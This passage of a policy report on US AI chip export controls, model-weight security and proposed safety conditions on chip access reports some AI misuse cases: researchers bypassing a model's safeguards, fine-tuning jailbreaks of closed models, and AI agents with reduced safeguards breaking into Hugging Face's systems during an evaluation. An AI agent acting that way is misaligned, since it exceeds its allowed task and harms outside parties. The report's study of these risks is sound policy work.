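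These limits depended on location and nationality. A developer in Malaysia would have needed permission for work that a developer in a top-tier country could do freely, however careful either was. BIS could in theory have required safety tests as a condition of permission, but paragraph 7 mentions none.

The human rights terms governed the recipient's conduct more directly. Paragraph 1 required an approved company to have either a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. Paragraph 9 made the company responsible for ensuring that nobody used controlled goods to support human rights abuses or the repression of democracy. BIS named censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive genetic collection as examples. An operator could violate this term even if it served only approved customers and kept every chip on site.

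Compliance would have been hard to verify. The same software can search camera footage for a missing child or a dissident, so an inspector would need to know who was using it and why. The paragraph also left room for disagreement over which surveillance is "arbitrary or unlawful," especially if the host country's law permits it.

### Sorting the requirements

The table applies the three tests to the requirements of both versions. Numbers refer to paragraphs of Supplement No. 10, and "2024" refers to the original program. Paragraph 19 is omitted because it only sets out penalties.

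| Requirement | Whom does the harm come from? | What counts as a breach? | When does the duty end? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny access to restricted parties and limit the computing power sold to them (2024) | A third party | They get access or too much computing power | When no chips remain | Diversion |
| Secure the site, network, supply chain, shipments and disposal; plan for incidents (2024; 3, 14, 16, 17) | A third party | The operator neglects a precaution | When no chips remain | Diversion |
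| Vet owners, partners and staff (2024; 2, 3, 13, 18) | A third party | A forbidden or unreported tie | When no chips remain | Diversion |
| Do not transfer chips without permission; give 60 days' notice of moves between countries (2024; 4, 5) | A third party | An unapproved or unannounced move | When no chips remain | Diversion |
| Keep computing power within geographic limits (6) | Possible diverters in the host country | Too much computing power in one place | When no chips remain | Diversion, and also keeps computing power in the US |
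| Report chip inventories and customers (2024; 10) | A third party | A false or missing report | When no chips remain | Diversion |
| Plan, report and log how computing is used (2024; 15) | A third party or the recipient | A false or missing record | When no chips remain | Both |
| Keep records and admit inspectors (2024; 11) | A third party or the recipient | Missing records or a refusal | When no chips remain | Both |
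| Train the most advanced models only in permitted places and for permitted customers (7) | Developers in or from other countries | Training in the wrong place or for the wrong customer | When the company gives up such training | Both |
| Store and protect model weights as specified (8, 14, 15) | Mainly a thief | Weights in the wrong place or poorly guarded | When the company no longer holds the weights | Both |
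| Do not support restricted military or intelligence bodies (9) | A third party | Such a body benefits | When no controlled goods remain | Diversion |
| Avoid other prohibited uses, such as weapons work (2024; 9) | The recipient or a customer | A forbidden use | When no controlled goods remain | Both |
| Respect human rights and prevent abuses (1, 9) | The recipient or a customer | An abuse, or no credible plan to prevent one | When no controlled goods remain | Mainly conduct |
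| Obtain a promise from the host government (2024; 12) | Depends on the promise | The promise is missing, broken or withdrawn | When the governments end it | Depends on the promise |

The human rights terms are conduct conditions by the first two tests, but the duty to prevent abuses applied only while someone was using controlled goods. The 2024 program had a broader rule of this kind. Under section 748.15, an operator's conditions on a type of chip lapsed once that chip no longer needed a license for the country. This rule suits a ban on resale but not a testing duty, because BIS might stop requiring a license for an old chip while developers were still using thousands of them to train dangerous models, and the testing duty would then end.

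### Was there any duty to develop or test models safely?

Neither the 2024 rule's example conditions nor Supplement No. 10 required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, adopt a safety framework or report an accident caused by AI. The incident plan was part of the operator's information security plan. The operator had to report breaches of its own obligations to BIS, but a dangerous model was not in itself a breach.

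An exemption at the end of Supplement No. 10 said that none of the supplement's provisions were to prevent the intentional publication of model weights, data or code. A company therefore had to guard weights against theft while it kept them secret, but the supplement did not stop it from publishing them, even untested. BIS had warned in the 2024 rule that advanced models could make it easier to develop biological and chemical weapons, a danger that exists whether the weights are stolen or published.

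The operator in the earlier example sold its approved customers an untested model that could help an amateur make a pathogen. Under the 2025 terms, it would have needed permission to train the model only if it was outside the top tier of countries and the model was among the most advanced. Otherwise, it could have trained and sold the model without breaking any of these terms. It might have been in breach later if a customer used the model for weapons work, but by then it would have been too late for the safety test.

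### What is in force now

None of the 2025 requirements took effect in practice. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and partner governments. But the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, where Supplement No. 10 still appeared in August 2026, seven months after the delayed security duties were supposed to begin.

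The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, saying it was removing the worldwide license requirement and the rule's "other regulatory changes." Those changes included universal and national status and Supplement No. 10. The Data Center VEU program predated the rule, so the rescission should restore the program as it stood in October 2024.

That is the most natural reading, but it is not certain, because BIS did not reverse every change. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a license exception for making advanced chips, among other things. The November rule also amended part 748 of the regulations, which contains the VEU program, so whether an operator can still apply depends on the amended wording of section 748.15.

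If the 2024 program has survived, it may matter more than before, because the November rule's license requirement for five more countries would widen the program's reach. A Malaysian operator, for instance, could seek approval for its data center instead of a license for each shipment, if it met the conditions and its government gave the assurances.

It is also uncertain whether BIS ever approved a data center. Nixon Peabody reported that BIS had publicly named none on the program's first day, as would be expected. Exporters can use the authorization only for companies on a public list, Supplement No. 7 to Part 748, so any approval in use should appear there. If BIS approved none, the program is evidence of what the United States was prepared to ask, but not of whether any operator would have accepted the terms.

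## Is model-weight security a safeguard against theft or a rule about AI development?

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 44 days on 20,000 of the strongest chips that BIS will consider licensing for China. If the resulting model weights fill a one-terabyte file, a thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy them in a little over two hours and load them onto eight Nvidia H200s. Theft could therefore give a country a model that it cannot import enough chips to train.

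Stealing model weights defeats the same controls as diversion, though it is not strictly diversion because no chips or computing power change hands. In its January 2025 rule, BIS considered the danger greater for weights than for chips, since stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously." But the thief gains only one model, which newer ones will overtake, and would still need a great many chips to serve millions of users or train a successor.

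Precautions against the theft of model weights mostly affect people doing legitimate work. If only a few employees may open the weights, other researchers cannot study them directly. Slow outbound connections make it harder for engineers to move experimental versions between sites, and background checks limit whom the developer can hire. A duty to keep weights secret also prohibits the developer from publishing them.

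### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, proposed a widely used scale of security levels (SLs) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level should stop attackers with roughly the resources shown, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Attacker's approximate resources | Typical measures |
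|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic precautions, such as software updates |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good general industry practice, such as strong log-ins and encryption |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, a program against insider threats |
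| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Several independent layers of defense and strict limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks and hardware built to protect weights while the model runs |

Up to SL2, a developer takes the same computer security measures as any careful company. From SL3 on, it must also guard against its own staff, which changes how researchers work. Asking for SL2 therefore hardly regulates AI development, but a supplier state that asks for SL5 may be deciding how a laboratory is organized.

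There is little public evidence of how well companies protect their model weights, and most of it comes from the companies. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had adopted more than 100 security controls for its strongest model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and Anthropic's policy excluded state programs that specifically target the company. That places the goal near SL3 and below SL4. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND levels for models that reach certain danger thresholds, but it does not show what security the company has achieved. RAND expected that defending against the most capable states would take several more years of investment.

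Large data centers are even harder to place on RAND's security scale. The biggest American cloud companies hold FedRAMP High approval for some services, and BIS chose that standard for approved data centers in 2025. But FedRAMP assessors check general cloud security and do not assign a RAND level. If a supplier state required SL4 in a license today, it could not tell from public evidence which companies would pass, at home or abroad.

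### The control on closed weights

BIS briefly had a rule aimed at weights themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091, to the agency's control list. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to any country would have required a license. Published weights needed none, and the rule put no new restrictions on customers abroad using closed models over the internet.

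The control also reached weights that had never been in the United States. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, treated a data center full of controlled chips like a factory built with American technology. Weights above the threshold produced there fell under US law, as did fine-tuned or compressed versions of them. A Malaysian company that trained such a model with its own staff, data and electricity could still have needed a US license to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

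Companies headquartered in the top tier of trusted countries could hold controlled weights without a license almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS did not need to have approved the data center, but the facility had to meet the rules on site security, AI system security and staff vetting in Supplement No. 10. A cloud company that helped train a model with controlled weights for a customer headquartered outside the top tier was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

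Theft was the main reason for the control. BIS also said that slower diffusion would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the weights spread. This second reason applies to honest holders of the weights as well as thieves. But the rule did not require anyone to use the time for testing, so any gain in safety depended on what developers chose to do.

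BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it removed 4E091 from the regulations, as Morrison Foerster reported. The Commerce Department had said in 2025 that the rule as a whole "would have stifled American innovation," according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The BIS announcement of the November rule discusses chips and remote computing but does not mention weights.

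The removal matters most for weights that a foreign company trains itself. The provision that brought foreign-trained weights under US law applied only to items listed under 4E091, so it no longer covers anything. To protect such weights now, the United States would probably have to write a condition into the chip license, as it did in January 2026 for Chinese cloud providers and their customers.

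### The letter about Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without using 4E091, which was still in the regulations. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

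On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for something it could previously export freely. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, required Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either of two models to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person," wherever located. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said this included its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

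Nobody had stolen any weights. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An administration official gave a similar account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), adding that officials had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

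Anthropic disputed the danger. When it repeated the tests, much weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one working exploit in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but they are specific enough for another laboratory to check.

The restriction lasted 18 days. On June 26 a second letter allowed Mythos 5 to go to listed organizations, and on June 30 Lutnick withdrew all the controls. He cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models for testing, and prompt notice of serious ways to bypass their safeguards.

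Some of these promises continued existing work, and the published wording does not make the withdrawal depend on them. But the June 26 letter recorded that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick justified the action as preventing diversion, but it ended with changes to how Anthropic tests and releases its models. A supplier state might put similar pressure on a foreign chip buyer without publishing a conduct condition.

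### What power remains over models

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person.

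The letter was weakest where it treated use of a model as an export. A user who types a question receives an answer, not the weights or code. BIS had advised companies for years that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that a rival could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that there is no reason to treat distillation differently.

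The same essay concludes that access to the weights themselves, by contrast, probably does count as a release of technology. BIS would therefore have a stronger legal basis for stopping a developer from sending weights abroad, or from letting foreign employees work with them directly, than for cutting off customers. Limiting foreign employees' access would also restrict how the developer staffs its work.

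An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other departments do not necessarily review letters of this kind as they would a license application. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models," according to S&P Global (2026). Removing 4E091 in November therefore ended the published rule but left this less predictable power in place. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could next set technical thresholds and list models that exceed them under a temporary classification, which would at least let every developer know whether its models were covered.

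### An American model in a foreign data center

Suppose an American developer rents space in a Malaysian data center and stores a closed model there to serve customers in Asia. BIS accepted in 2025 that American developers might need to keep models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A weight-security duty would require the Malaysian operator to guard the servers, vet its staff and limit outgoing data.

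As with a duty to lock up chips, the harm would come from a thief, and the operator would be in breach if it neglected a precaution. The two duties differ only on the third test, because the duty to protect the weights ends when they leave the building, even though the chips may stay for years. The operator is looking after someone else's property, and its own plans for AI are unaffected. The condition is therefore close to pure diversion prevention, and the model's owner would probably demand much of it by contract anyway.

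### A model the recipient trained itself

Suppose the Malaysian company trains its own closed model on imported chips. The supplier state has the same reason to worry about theft, because a rival that steals the model benefits from the computing done on the exported chips. But the precautions now affect the company's own researchers and networks, and perhaps its choice of customers.

The developer also wants to protect its weights, since a stolen model is worth less, but it probably wants less protection than the supplier does. A developer that loses its weights to a foreign intelligence service may lose few customers, so it has little commercial reason to pay for SL4 or SL5, the levels that matter most to a supplier worried about China. Any security the supplier demands beyond what the developer would choose for itself regulates the developer's business for the supplier's benefit.

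A duty only to secure model weights would still let the company sell them to a buyer who protected them equally well. 4E091 also required permission for the transfer. That gave the United States a say in who could buy a foreign company's product, which a recipient state may find harder to accept than requirements for guards and slow connections.

### A model the recipient wants to publish

If the company publishes its weights, no one needs to steal them, because anyone can download them, including the rival the precautions were meant to stop. A duty to keep weights secure, read literally, therefore forbids publication. The duty is then a conduct condition by all three tests, since the harm comes from the recipient's own decision, the breach is a way of deploying AI, and the duty could last as long as the model is dangerous, whatever happens to the chips.

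The United States avoided this result in 2025 by exempting published weights. This meant that a developer that found the security rules too expensive could escape them by releasing its weights to everyone. The exemption makes little sense for a supplier concerned only with theft, because publication gives rivals the same file they would otherwise have to steal. It makes more sense as a judgment that the benefits of open models and the freedom to publish outweigh that loss. US export rules already exempt widely published software for reasons related to free speech.

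Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues for openness from the standpoint of countries with few chips. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI processors. A government elsewhere can download a published model, adapt it to local languages and laws, and run it without sending its citizens' data abroad. If supplier states prevent this, Gomes expects users to turn to unsupervised tools or to providers outside Western rules. On this view, a ban on publishing models would do the most harm to the states with the least computing power.

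The usual reply is that nobody can recall a published model or control how people alter it. Gomes, citing the UK AI Security Institute, concedes that users can remove a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. He argues that closed models are vulnerable too, because researchers broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through its official fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But a company that controls access can close that service, ban the customer or add a filter, as Anthropic did within three weeks. These remedies don't work once the weights are public.

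Gomes's prediction about displaced users rests on weaker evidence. Much of it concerns chip smuggling and employees who use forbidden chatbots at work, and neither shows what would happen if fewer developers published weights. A simpler objection to a ban is that it would achieve little while equally capable open models exist elsewhere. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer known for publishing its weights, was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit. The case for restricting publication is therefore strongest for a model that can do something dangerous that no published model can.

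To apply that standard, someone would have to find out before the model's release what it can do. A supplier that wanted to forbid only dangerous publications would need to require testing as well as security.

### How easy would it be to adopt?

| Case | Whom does the harm come from? | What counts as a breach? | When does the duty end? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American weights in a foreign data center | A thief | The operator neglects a precaution | When the weights leave the site | Mainly diversion |
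| The recipient's own closed weights | A thief | The recipient neglects a precaution in its own work | When the recipient no longer holds the weights | Both |
| Weights the recipient wants to publish | The recipient | Publication | When the model is no longer dangerous | Conduct |

For the first two cases, weight security is probably the easiest of the five proposed conduct conditions for a supplier to adopt. BIS has already drafted detailed requirements, and it justifies them the same way it justifies controlling chips. An inspector can check guards, access lists and network limits without learning how the model works, although a network diagram could help an attacker. Recipients also have some reason of their own to agree.

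A supplier would find it easiest to start by requiring about SL3 for closed models and explicitly exempting publication. Requiring SL5 would hold foreign companies to a standard that American developers may not meet, and a recipient state could fairly call that a trade barrier. Staff rules based on where people used to work would also cause more resentment than rules about physical and network security.

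Weight security does little, however, to prevent harm by the recipient itself. The operator in the earlier example could protect its untested model from theft by any intelligence service and continue selling approved customers the model's help with pathogens.

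## Which proposals would make chip access depend on safe AI development?

The argument for conduct conditions starts from the harm that an approved recipient can do in other countries without diverting any chips. Its AI models could break into computers abroad over the internet, or help an amateur in another country make a pathogen.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into its internal systems. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. The following week OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, said that its own models had done it during an evaluation for which it had reduced their safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had taken tens of thousands of automated actions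 over a weekend.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also treated the episode as a test of the European Union's AI Act. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by December the EU was weighing formal investigations of the two companies over agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other companies. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A government that can't be sure of a legal remedy after harm occurs has a reason to set conditions beforehand, and a chip purchase is one of the few times a foreign developer has to ask it for something.

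The case does not fit the argument perfectly, because OpenAI is based in the main supplier state and no export condition would have bound its work at home. The break-in also happened during a test, so a condition requiring developers to test their models would not have prevented it unless it also said how to isolate a model during testing. A duty to report accidents quickly might have helped more, since Hugging Face spent days not knowing who had attacked it.

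### Withholding chips from states that do not regulate AI

Three of the four main proposals would make a state's access to chips depend on how it regulates its own developers. No supplier state has adopted any of them.

Belfield's version, the Secure Chips Agreement, would build on existing export controls in four phases. In the first, supplier states would give each top chip a unique ID and record every transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. In the second, whoever held a chip would be responsible for its loss, and auditors would make random checks. In the third, manufacturers would add security features to the chips, such as a way to confirm their location. These three phases mostly guard against diversion, but one of the hardware features would also control AI development by preventing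 a large training run from starting until several parties had approved it.

In the fourth phase, supplier states would withhold large quantities of the best chips from any state outside the safeguards of a new International AI Agency (IAIA). Belfield models the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the chip ban on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states that do not accept those inspections. The ban would achieve little if a regulated state could secretly resell chips to an unregulated neighbor, so the measures against diversion have to work first.

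O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed an arrangement more like a bargain. Members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping non-members from undercutting either commitment, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The safety standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe. If tests showed that a model had no dangerous capabilities, each member would decide how to regulate it.

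The benefits are meant to compensate states for the burden of regulation. O'Keefe suggests subsidized access to advanced models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. He wants the states that would receive these benefits to lead in designing them. He also warns that a state that received chips and model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Cash carries the same risk, but a supplier can end access to a model it hosts itself.

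*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the oldest and most detailed of the three schemes. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would normally certify countries' regulatory systems rather than companies. Its main model is civil aviation, where an international body sets safety standards and the United States can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short of them.

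To win certification, a state might have to license developers of models above a set size, companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training, and data centers with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 FLOP as an example threshold for models and said regulators would need to adjust it over time. That adjustment would be necessary because the 20,000 chips in the earlier example could perform that much computing in under 11 hours.

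Certified states could refuse to export chips to uncertified states, and would refuse to import products made with AI from such states. The import ban gives this scheme some leverage over a country that makes all its own chips, which the other proposals lack. But the ban would be very hard to enforce. Under the strictest version, customs officers would have to keep out a car if its designers had used a model trained in an uncertified country.

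Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring every certified state to write these trade restrictions into its own law. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort, which each government would prefer to leave to another. If the penalty is already law everywhere, governments need to make that effort only to avoid imposing it. However, the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left. To support trade penalties in general, they cite research which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. That evidence is encouraging but indirect, since governments may attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already take seriously.

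### Building the condition into the chip

Gomes proposes allowing wider chip exports if manufacturers build in a tamper-resistant module that can record and limit how the chips are used. He describes this "safety-conditioned export framework" in one passage of his paper on open-weight models, as an extension of the Validated End User program and the AI Diffusion Rule. Manufacturers could sell in more markets, and governments could check compliance wherever the chips ended up, even in a rival's data center.

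Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on approved hardware, so that nobody could copy them freely. Each chip would also report its status at regular intervals or lose some of its performance. By his own account, these rules do not restrict what anyone may build, train or deploy, so at first they would mainly provide visibility. A later multilateral system would also confirm that developers had completed safety evaluations before release. Hardware may not be able to do all this reliably, and no chips on sale offer the full set of features.

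### How the four compare

| | Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Safety-conditioned exports (Gomes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The state, which must regulate its companies | The state, which must regulate its companies | The state, which must license developers and data centers | The chip manufacturer and, through the chip, its user |
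| Who sets the standard? | The IAIA, building on the work of national AI safety institutes | Member states, by negotiation | The IAIO, with national regulators | States, by negotiation |
| Who certifies compliance? | The IAIA | No single certifier: the organization's experts, other members and the most powerful states all check | The IAIO | A multilateral body and regional authorities, using records from the chips |
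| What triggers denial? | The state stays outside the IAIA or has not shown that it meets the safeguards | The state never joins, or the members expel it for noncompliance | The state's rules are too weak, or it fails to enforce them | Sustained breaches suspend certification; serious or repeated ones can lead states to cut off chips |
| How does a state regain access? | It complies, and the supplier states reassess it | No procedure given | It brings its regulation up to standard, with technical help if needed | It corrects a first breach under closer monitoring; no procedure given after suspension |

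The last row has the least detail. A penalty is more likely to change a government's behavior if the government knows how to end it. In aviation, for example, the International Civil Aviation Organization and specialists from four countries trained officials on site in Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit, and Trager and colleagues report that the country resolved the safety concern.

Applying the conditions to states also creates problems that applying them to companies would avoid. If a government fails to enforce its rules, the penalty falls on the country's hospitals and universities as well as on the careless developer. If the government has a good system on paper, a careless developer can keep buying chips until the national regulator notices. Trager and colleagues allow for a stricter option, in which exports depend on outside monitoring of individual companies, but they expect it to be controversial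 because it extends one country's law into another.

The three state-based schemes address the harm in the earlier example, where an operator sold its approved customers an untested model capable of helping with a pathogen, better than Gomes's three starting rules do. Under any of the state-based schemes, the operator's government would have needed a law requiring a test in place before the chips arrived, and would have risked the whole country's supply by ignoring the sale. Under Gomes's rules, the chips would have recorded the training run, but the operator could still have sold the model untested. The advantage of the state-based schemes depends on the outside body being able to tell whether the law is enforced.

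### Do chips stay scarce?

All four proposals work only if recipients can't easily get chips elsewhere. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from an independent supply chain. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British research institute Chatham House, argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint because smuggling is widespread and developers get more from less hardware.

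The figures on Chinese production support a position between the two. Even the higher estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, 800,000 chips, is well below the number of H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered. China seems to have too few good chips for its own developers, and it cannot currently replace Nvidia worldwide.

But China could supply a small buyer without being able to replace Nvidia worldwide. A state that wanted 20,000 Huawei chips would take 2.5% of the higher production estimate, or 10% of the lower one. It would need more than 20,000 to match that many H200s, but the Chinese government might well spare them to win over a country the United States had turned away. The threat to withhold chips is therefore weaker against small buyers than against those that want hundreds of thousands. This helps the proposals, because the largest buyers are also the ones best able to train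 dangerous new models.

### Does dangerous AI still require many chips?

Belfield acknowledges that the case for his institutions would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved sharply or developers could spread training over many small sites. Chatham House offers DeepSeek as evidence that this is happening. DeepSeek released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals, which the institute attributes to better memory management and the use of synthetic data. But DeepSeek probably still relied partly on Nvidia chips, which weakens the example, and Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power.

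A more basic problem is that the proposals treat a developer that has fallen behind as safe. A commercial developer has good reason to comply if losing access to new chips would leave it behind its rivals. But suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 20,000 chips to train today would take about 740 in three years. A company with 740 old chips could then train that model, and it could still help someone make a pathogen, even though the leaders would have used the same improvements to build something far more capable. A limit based on chip access therefore delays the spread of a given danger, and its designers would have to keep lowering the threshold or use the delay to prepare defenses.

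A state can skip training by using a model whose weights have been published. Gomes points to Qwen3.5, a Chinese model family released in February 2026 with official instructions and compressed versions for running it locally. Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the Fable 5 exploit, is another example. A state that lost access to chips could download such models the same day, but it could not easily serve them to millions of people, and it could not train a leading model of its own. Those losses are serious for a government that wants to develop AI, but may be tolerable for one that only wants to use it.

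Conduct conditions would therefore serve a narrower purpose than proposed. They cannot recall what is already public, and they have little influence over Chinese developers who can manage with domestic chips. They could still affect the first appearance of a new danger if the developer is somewhere that depends on imported chips.

### Would the suppliers act together?

Belfield's proposal needs only five places to cooperate at the start: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the certification scheme, likewise suggests that a few major players could begin with a very partial agreement on standards. The small number makes a deal easier to negotiate but also means that one defection could ruin it. Existing export control groups try to prevent this by having members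 agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell.

Chatham House describes US export policy as inconsistent, with Congress advancing bills to tighten the controls while the administration relaxed them. Allies whose factories depend on these decisions can't plan for them. Governments would find it harder to agree on safety standards than on shipments, because they would have to agree on which AI development is dangerous. Belfield's plan assumed that the United States would be among the states regulating advanced AI, and cited a 2023 executive order that set reporting duties for large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A supplier without binding rules would struggle to require them of a recipient, and might fail its own certification.

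Despite these difficulties, the United States could take the smaller step of putting a safety condition in its own export licenses, without waiting for an international agency. It would then have to set the standard and check compliance itself, and recipients would have no neutral body to appeal to.

### Should chip controls serve only national security?

The main opposing view is that chip controls should be used only to keep computing power from military rivals, and that every added aim makes them less effective at this.

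Part of the case against adding safety conditions is about enforcement. The officials who enforce export controls trace shipments, owners and shell companies. They have no particular skill in judging whether a developer tested its model well, and doing so would leave them less time to trace chips. If a government promised excellent safety laws but tolerated smuggling, an official responsible for both goals might accept the bargain, whereas one responsible only for preventing smuggling would refuse it. Allies who agree about China's military may also disagree about AI safety, and that dispute could damage their cooperation on the military issue.

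Some buyers will also avoid a condition by going elsewhere. If an operator in Southeast Asia responds to a testing requirement by buying from Huawei, the United States loses the sale, the customer records, the inspections and the safety condition. Buyers can also turn to smugglers. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Denying chips to states for poor safety regulation would give such networks new customers, many of whom pose no military threat.

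People do switch when restrictions get in their way. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that analysts working on the July break-in turned to a Chinese model because the guardrails on commercial ones obstructed them. Changing models takes minutes, however, while changing the chips in a data center means new hardware and software and probably weaker performance. The anecdote shows that the motive exists but is weak evidence of how many chip buyers would act on it.

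Gomes favors hardware controls but takes seriously the warning that governments could use them for purposes other than safety, such as shutting down inconvenient research or favoring particular companies. He would require several governments to approve any shutdown and would make the rules expire unless renewed.

Supporters of conduct conditions can answer the objection by arguing that some safety risks are also national security risks. BIS cited the danger of biological weapons when it justified its controls, and an epidemic started with the help of a model from a friendly country would kill as many Americans as one started with the help of a stolen model. By this reasoning, a narrow condition meant to prevent mass-casualty weapons or large cyberattacks already serves national security. The argument doesn't cover conditions on bias, labor or copyright, so a supplier that accepted it would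 have to leave those out.

The controls already have more than one aim, as the commercial terms for H200 sales show, but that is a poor argument for adding safety conditions. If mixed aims have already made allies doubt American motives, adding another could deepen the doubt. A supplier who wants safety conditions should drop the commercial ones.

Belfield and Trager and colleagues both propose a more practical way to enforce safety conditions, in which a specialist body would judge safety and export officials would only check whether the recipient held a valid certificate. Belfield notes that data-center inspections could serve both safety oversight and the prevention of diversion, since comparing usage reports with the chips on site could also show whether any chips had gone missing. This arrangement cannot work until such a body exists, and it would still be expensive. O'Keefe warns that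 arms control agencies are chronically short of funds.

Buyers can leave under any division of labor, so the supplier has to offer something in return. O'Keefe would offer a share in the benefits of AI, and Gomes a wider choice of chips. Belfield adds that for China, a route to certified access would be better than a complete ban. But BIS has since opened a route to H200s that requires no safety regulation. The offer has to be worth more to the recipient than a somewhat worse chip with no conditions. For a buyer of several hundred thousand chips it probably is, because no other supplier can fill the order. But a supplier would be wise to ask a buyer of a few thousand for little beyond precautions against diversion.

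## Could a published safety framework, testing and incident reports be conditions of access?

A supplier that wanted to put a safety condition in a large buyer's license could start from existing texts. Twelve AI developers had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, an American research group, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. California, New York and the European Union have built legal duties around them.

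One of the twelve developers is G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025, the United States approved G42 and one other Gulf company to receive Blackwell chips. G42's framework therefore shows what a chip importer has promised voluntarily.

### What a framework contains

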